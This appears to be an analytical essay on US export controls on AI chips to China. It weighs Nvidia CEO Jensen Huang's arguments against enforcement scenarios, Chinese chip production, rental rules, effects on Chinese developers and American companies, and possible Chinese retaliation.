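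Rogelberg reports that at the hearing Huang also defended remote access, calling it "a feature of the last policy" rather than a loophole. He is right about the law for ordinary rentals, but that doesn't show that the policy was a good one. He also said that day that using chips remotely is largely the same as possessing them, but if so, a government that bans possession has every reason to ban remote use too.

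The senators gave Huang little sympathy. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused him of having put profits ahead of national security for years. Huang conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*), but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules.

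A bigger problem for Huang's argument is that Beijing wants to replace American chips whatever Washington does. China set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the controls on AI chips. When Washington offered H200s in 2026, Chinese officials held up the imports. Ferreira (2026) describes Moonshot, in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, as having got around both Chinese import controls and American export controls. So Chinese developers want Nvidia's chips more than their government does. Selling more would slow Chinese self-reliance only if Beijing let the chips in, which Huang can't promise.

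### Rhodium's two scenarios

Rhodium Group tested both policies by comparing the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese companies. In the first scenario, President Trump makes deals with China and steers Chinese demand to the largest American cloud companies. In the second, the administration and Congress enforce controls on remote access and smuggling, and withdraw permission to sell H200s to China. Both scenarios assume that Washington closes off smuggling and unregulated rentals, which would be difficult.

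| Scenario | US advantage in 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip output stays weak | 2030, if Chinese chip output grows strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer Chinese demand to US cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforce controls and withdraw H200 licenses | 12 times, up from 6 | 17 times | 5 times |

The starting point looks reasonable. A researcher quoted in EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) put the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 70% and China's at 10%, which is also a ratio of seven to one. That ratio leaves out the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

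Ratios like these jump around when the smaller number is very small, so it helps to turn them into amounts. Set the American total in 2030 at 100 in every case. Chinese companies would then have:

| | Weak Chinese output | Strong Chinese output |
|---|---|---|
| Steer demand to US cloud companies | 100 ÷ 5 = 20 | 100 ÷ 3 ≈ 33 |
| Enforce controls | 100 ÷ 17 ≈ 6 | 100 ÷ 5 = 20 |

Strong Chinese chip output and a US choice of deals over enforcement would each add 13 or 14 points in 2030, regardless of the other, so they matter about equally. Strong output changes the ratio most under enforcement, from 17 to 5, because Chinese companies would then get most of their chips from their own production.

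Rhodium varies Chinese output separately from American policy, but Huang argues that the two are connected. If enforcement makes Chinese output grow, the choice in 2030 is between deals with weak output and enforcement with strong output. Both give the United States a fivefold advantage. Huang's side could argue that deals are the better option, because most of China's 20 points would sit in American data centers or come from American suppliers, whereas under enforcement China would own nearly all of them. But if Chinese output depends mainly on access to chipmaking equipment, enforcement gives the United States a clearly larger advantage than deals would, 17-fold rather than fivefold if output is weak and fivefold rather than threefold if it is strong.

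The case for enforcement also depends on the date. In 2027 enforcement gives an advantage of 12 rather than 7, and Chinese factories can't do much to change that in a year. Someone who expects AI to take over AI research by 2028 should give those figures the most weight and favor enforcement. If the change is expected to be slower, 2030 and later years matter more, and the answer then depends on Chinese factories.

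The ratios are also an imperfect measure of who is ahead. Much of the American computing power is used to answer questions for customers around the world, so the labs don't have all of it for research. A chip in Virginia that Alibaba rents might also count on both sides of the ratio, which would make the first scenario look better than it is. Rhodium itself thinks fear of Chinese retaliation and changes in who has influence at the White House will most likely lead to a muddled outcome between the two scenarios.

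### How many chips China can make

Chinese chip production is growing from a low base. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia produces about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei, and Feith estimates that each Nvidia chip is five to eight times as powerful as a Huawei chip. Together, these estimates imply that Nvidia makes three to five times as many chips. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but not to catch up, because export controls limit its access to what it most needs for growth (*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, 2026).

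China has more trouble manufacturing chips than designing them. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes 15 companies competing for the same limited production lines at SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. Funding another designer would mostly raise the price of access to those lines. The shortage of high-bandwidth memory also limits output, even when SMIC can make the processors.

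Beijing plans to overcome US export limits by spending heavily on computing power. James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, reports that the network would run on 80% Chinese chips, possibly by 2028, but doubts that factories can supply them. Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, attributes that target to China's industry ministry and reports a budget of $532 billion over five years, which may overlap with the $295 billion plan.

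The 2030 target is easier to judge in H100s. Chinese officials usually count computing power at 16 bits, and an H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

9,800 × 10^18 ÷ (989 × 10^12) ≈ 9.9 million H100s

That is about half of the 20 million H100-equivalents that American companies' chips already provide worldwide. It is only slightly more than the 8.8 million that IFP expected Chinese companies to have by the end of 2027 under the old trends, counting rentals and smuggled chips. So even if Beijing meets its target, Chinese chips would take until 2030 to supply roughly the computing power that Chinese companies might have had three years earlier with American chips.

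Hart also mentions a reported plan by DeepSeek to install 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia. By Huawei's published figures, each chip has about half the 8-bit speed of an H100, so the site would equal about 80,000 H100s. That is enough to train a large model, and a little more than half of what ByteDance probably rents in the United States.

This makes controls on chipmaking equipment more important to the outcome in 2030 than most rules about rentals. The MATCH Act, one of the three export control bills in the December defense bill, covers this equipment. A country that can't buy the machines has trouble expanding production, even if its companies badly want local chips. Equipment controls are also the best answer to Huang's argument, because they let Washington restrict chip sales without Chinese factories filling the whole gap. They may stop working if China learns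 to make the machines itself.

### What Chinese developers expect

Chinese developers have begun to describe how losing foreign computing power would affect them, though mostly through unnamed sources. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to take a year or longer if it loses overseas access entirely, according to people cited in a Reuters story in The Business Times. The loss would come at a bad time for Moonshot because its next model, Kimi K4, would be much larger than K3, and the company was already looking for more Blackwell chips in July, according to Chen (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*.

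If Moonshot released a new model every year instead of every six months, its latest model would be six months old on average instead of three. The average gap with the American frontier would therefore grow by only three months, provided each new model were still as close to the frontier on its release day as before. But the larger K4 needs more chips just when Moonshot would have fewer, so its models would probably be somewhat weaker as well as less frequent.

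The new remote access rule could also delay Zhipu's GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion parameters, until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Tencent said in November that its next model would be late, and Alibaba said its cloud business would grow more slowly until 2028, according to EconoTimes. The rule had been in force for barely a week when most of this came out, so it can't have caused much damage yet. The companies were describing what they expected, and American controls are a convenient excuse for any delay.

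Some of the same reports support Huang. Alibaba plans to train its next model on Chinese chips. DeepSeek had already trained its V4-Pro model with Huawei chips and claimed performance near the frontier, according to TNW's *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms*. Zhipu responded to the shortage by building GLM-5.4 on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models about three or four times that size. If that is even half true, Zhipu can do without a good deal of computing power.

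Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told Bloomberg that companies such as Zhipu and Moonshot would suffer most from tighter rules because they do little besides build models. DeepSeek is better placed because it has put more work into efficient software and Huawei's hardware. Sun thinks Chinese chips can run some models, but that training frontier models still requires the most advanced processors.

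### What American companies lose

A refused sale costs an American company money only if it can't sell the chip to someone else. In April 2025, Washington required a license for the H20, Nvidia's weaker chip for China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for stock it could no longer use, and said it lost another $2.5 billion in sales that quarter. Its revenue that quarter still rose 69% from a year earlier, to $44.1 billion. The charge was so large because the H20, unlike the H200 or B200, had few buyers outside China.

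The sales at stake now are bigger. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimated that Nvidia could sell China up to about 890,000 H200s. At roughly $30,000 each, Nvidia would take in about $27 billion, and the US government would get a quarter of that under Trump's terms. Rentals abroad could matter even more. IFP expected them to grow by 1.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027. That equals 750,000 B200s, or about $37 billion of servers at current prices.

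These are upper limits on the loss, because other customers want the same hardware. The price of renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, according to an index in The Business Times. The rule, the Megaspeed scandal and the search by Asian data centers for American tenants all happened in or around that month. A 7% drop suggests that other renters took most of the capacity Chinese customers gave up, or that the market expected them to. If supply catches up with demand, losing a Chinese customer will cost Nvidia nearly the full price of a sale.

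Some lawful sales have stopped too. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, according to a Korean report that Nanos and colleagues cite. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they couldn't deliver servers already on order. The rule allows those shipments with a BIS license, and American-owned buyers don't need one. Suppliers seem to have decided that delaying shipments was safer than risking a violation while Congress was questioning Nvidia's chief executive.

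Compliance also costs money. Nvidia has created posts for a chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence, and its board has a new committee on national security and export controls. Nvidia can easily afford the salaries, but a distributor with 40 employees has to answer many of the same questions about its customers' owners and tenants, so its cost per server is much higher. American Action Forum, a center-right policy group, warns that controls stricter than those of allied governments also let foreign suppliers take American companies' customers. That risk is much greater for chipmaking machines, where Japanese and Dutch companies compete with American ones, than for advanced AI chips, where few foreign suppliers can offer an alternative yet.

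Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated in 2024 that earlier export controls had reduced the market value of affected American suppliers by $130 billion. They also found that suppliers dropped Chinese customers whom the controls didn't cover. The study covered a wide range of technology rather than AI chips in particular, and Nvidia's shares rose sharply over much of the same period.

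### Chinese models on American servers

Chip rules also don't stop Americans from downloading Chinese models and running them on their own hardware. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, Feldgoise and Dohmen, 2026) counts at least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, that offer DeepSeek's latest model.

None of these companies needs a license for this under the remote access rule. When Amazon runs DeepSeek's model in Ohio for a customer in Brazil, no chip leaves the US and no restricted company rents one. Running the model in Norway wouldn't require a license either, as long as neither the host nor its customers have headquarters in a restricted region. If the host paid DeepSeek a share of the revenue, BIS might ask whether the computing power was partly "for" DeepSeek, but that would be a very broad reading of the word.

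Chinese open-weight models have become popular on OpenRouter, a service that sends developers' requests to whichever model they choose. According to Lawfare, they went from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. That rise is remarkable, but people who use OpenRouter tend to compare prices and switch models often, while large companies usually buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud provider. The figure therefore reflects price-conscious developers more than the whole market.

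Bresnick and his co-authors see a contradiction in American policy. The US government wants the world to use American chips and American models, but the more American servers it helps install in Latin America or the Middle East, the more places there are to run Chinese models. Those models bring their developers revenue and influence without using any chips the developers own or rent. The remote access rule may even encourage this, because a Chinese developer that can't rent enough servers abroad can publish its model's weights and let Amazon run the model.

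American users also benefit from Chinese open models, which makes it hard to win support for a ban. China's commerce ministry said that nearly 200 American startups had asked Washington not to cut off their access to these models, according to a translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The claim suits the ministry, but the startups do have an interest in cheap models they can modify. In July the White House tried to separate the issues of openness and copying, backing open-weight models in general while accusing Moonshot of copying Anthropic's model, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Huang takes the same position in his third principle.

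Beijing may restrict these models before Washington does. Chinese officials have been considering limits on weights that would still let foreigners use the most advanced models online, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. Releasing weights is the one way Chinese developers can reach foreign users that American chip rules can't restrict. Without it, they would have to serve foreign customers themselves, from servers in China or rented ones abroad. The remote access rule would then matter much more, because it limits renting servers abroad.

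### How China could retaliate

China's strongest means of retaliation is its control of rare earths, the metals used in magnets for motors, missiles and many other products. Goujon and colleagues judged China dominant in critical raw materials, and most of the advantage comes from processing. In May 2025, after China began requiring export licenses for some rare earths in response to American tariffs, a shortage of magnets shut Ford's Chicago assembly plant for a week. The dispute hurt carmakers and their workers, who had no part in it, and retaliation for AI controls could easily hurt them again.

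Wei Sun says Beijing is likely to respond to the November rule with restrictions on rare earths and sanctions on companies that depend on Chinese suppliers. Beijing can also restrict technology and investment. TNW reports that it has planned to require government approval before Americans invest in China's top AI companies. That would deny Chinese startups some money and American investors some profits, but do little harm to anyone else.

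By early December, China had not answered the remote access rule with anything on the scale of its October 2025 rare earth controls. Xi Jinping was due to visit the United States that month, which gave both governments a reason to wait. The Treasury, which helped write the rule, also leads the trade talks with China, so the officials who closed the rental route had presumably considered how China would respond. They left the Affiliates Rule suspended and rentals inside the United States legal, and either could be a concession they are saving for the talks.

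The threat of Chinese retaliation is a reason to prefer narrow rules over broad ones like the Affiliates Rule, which Washington has already traded away. A limit on large rentals of AI computing power would affect perhaps a few dozen Chinese companies. Beijing cares a great deal about some of them, but it would have to decide whether to risk another crisis over magnets to protect Tencent's contract in Japan. Retaliation also hurts China, because each cutoff gives other countries a reason to build their own processing plants.

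### Evidence to watch for

Moonshot's Kimi K4 will be the next test of whether tighter rules slow Chinese AI. Moonshot released K3 in July 2026, so on its usual schedule K4 would come out in January 2027. If K4 comes out then and is as close to the American models as K3 was, either the warnings about foreign computing power were exaggerated or Moonshot found chips elsewhere. If it is delayed until summer, supporters of tighter controls will have some of the evidence they have lacked. But better defenses against distillation, which arrived at about the same time, could also explain a delay.

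Alibaba's next model bears more directly on self-reliance. A model near the frontier, trained on Chinese chips at a reasonable cost, would be good evidence for Huang's claim that controls push Chinese companies to succeed without Nvidia. A late or mediocre model would suggest that Beijing's targets far exceed what its factories can produce. Total Chinese chip output would be even stronger evidence. If Huawei's computing power rises from a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's to a tenth while controls on chipmaking equipment stay in force, Rhodium's projection of a fivefold advantage in 2030 becomes a better guess than its projection of a seventeenfold one.

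Rising output wouldn't prove that the controls caused it. Better evidence would be what Chinese companies do when they are free to buy American chips. If Beijing let in H200s and Huawei's orders fell, Huang would have a strong case that sales keep China dependent. If Beijing kept blocking imports, or companies bought H200s on top of every Huawei chip they could find, sales would only give China more computing power.

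Chip rental prices will show how much American companies are losing. If prices stay around $7 an hour for a few more months, other customers are absorbing the chips. The $37 billion of server sales would be a real loss if data halls in Johor sat empty and Nvidia's order book shrank.

The question about AI research is the hardest to test from outside, but American labs can be compared with each other because some have several times the computing power of others. If the best-equipped labs start to get further ahead as models take over more of the research, a lead in chips over China is probably worth a lot. If labs with less computing power keep matching them within a few months, that lead is worth less than Anthropic thinks, and the revenue and influence that Huang wants to keep should count for more.
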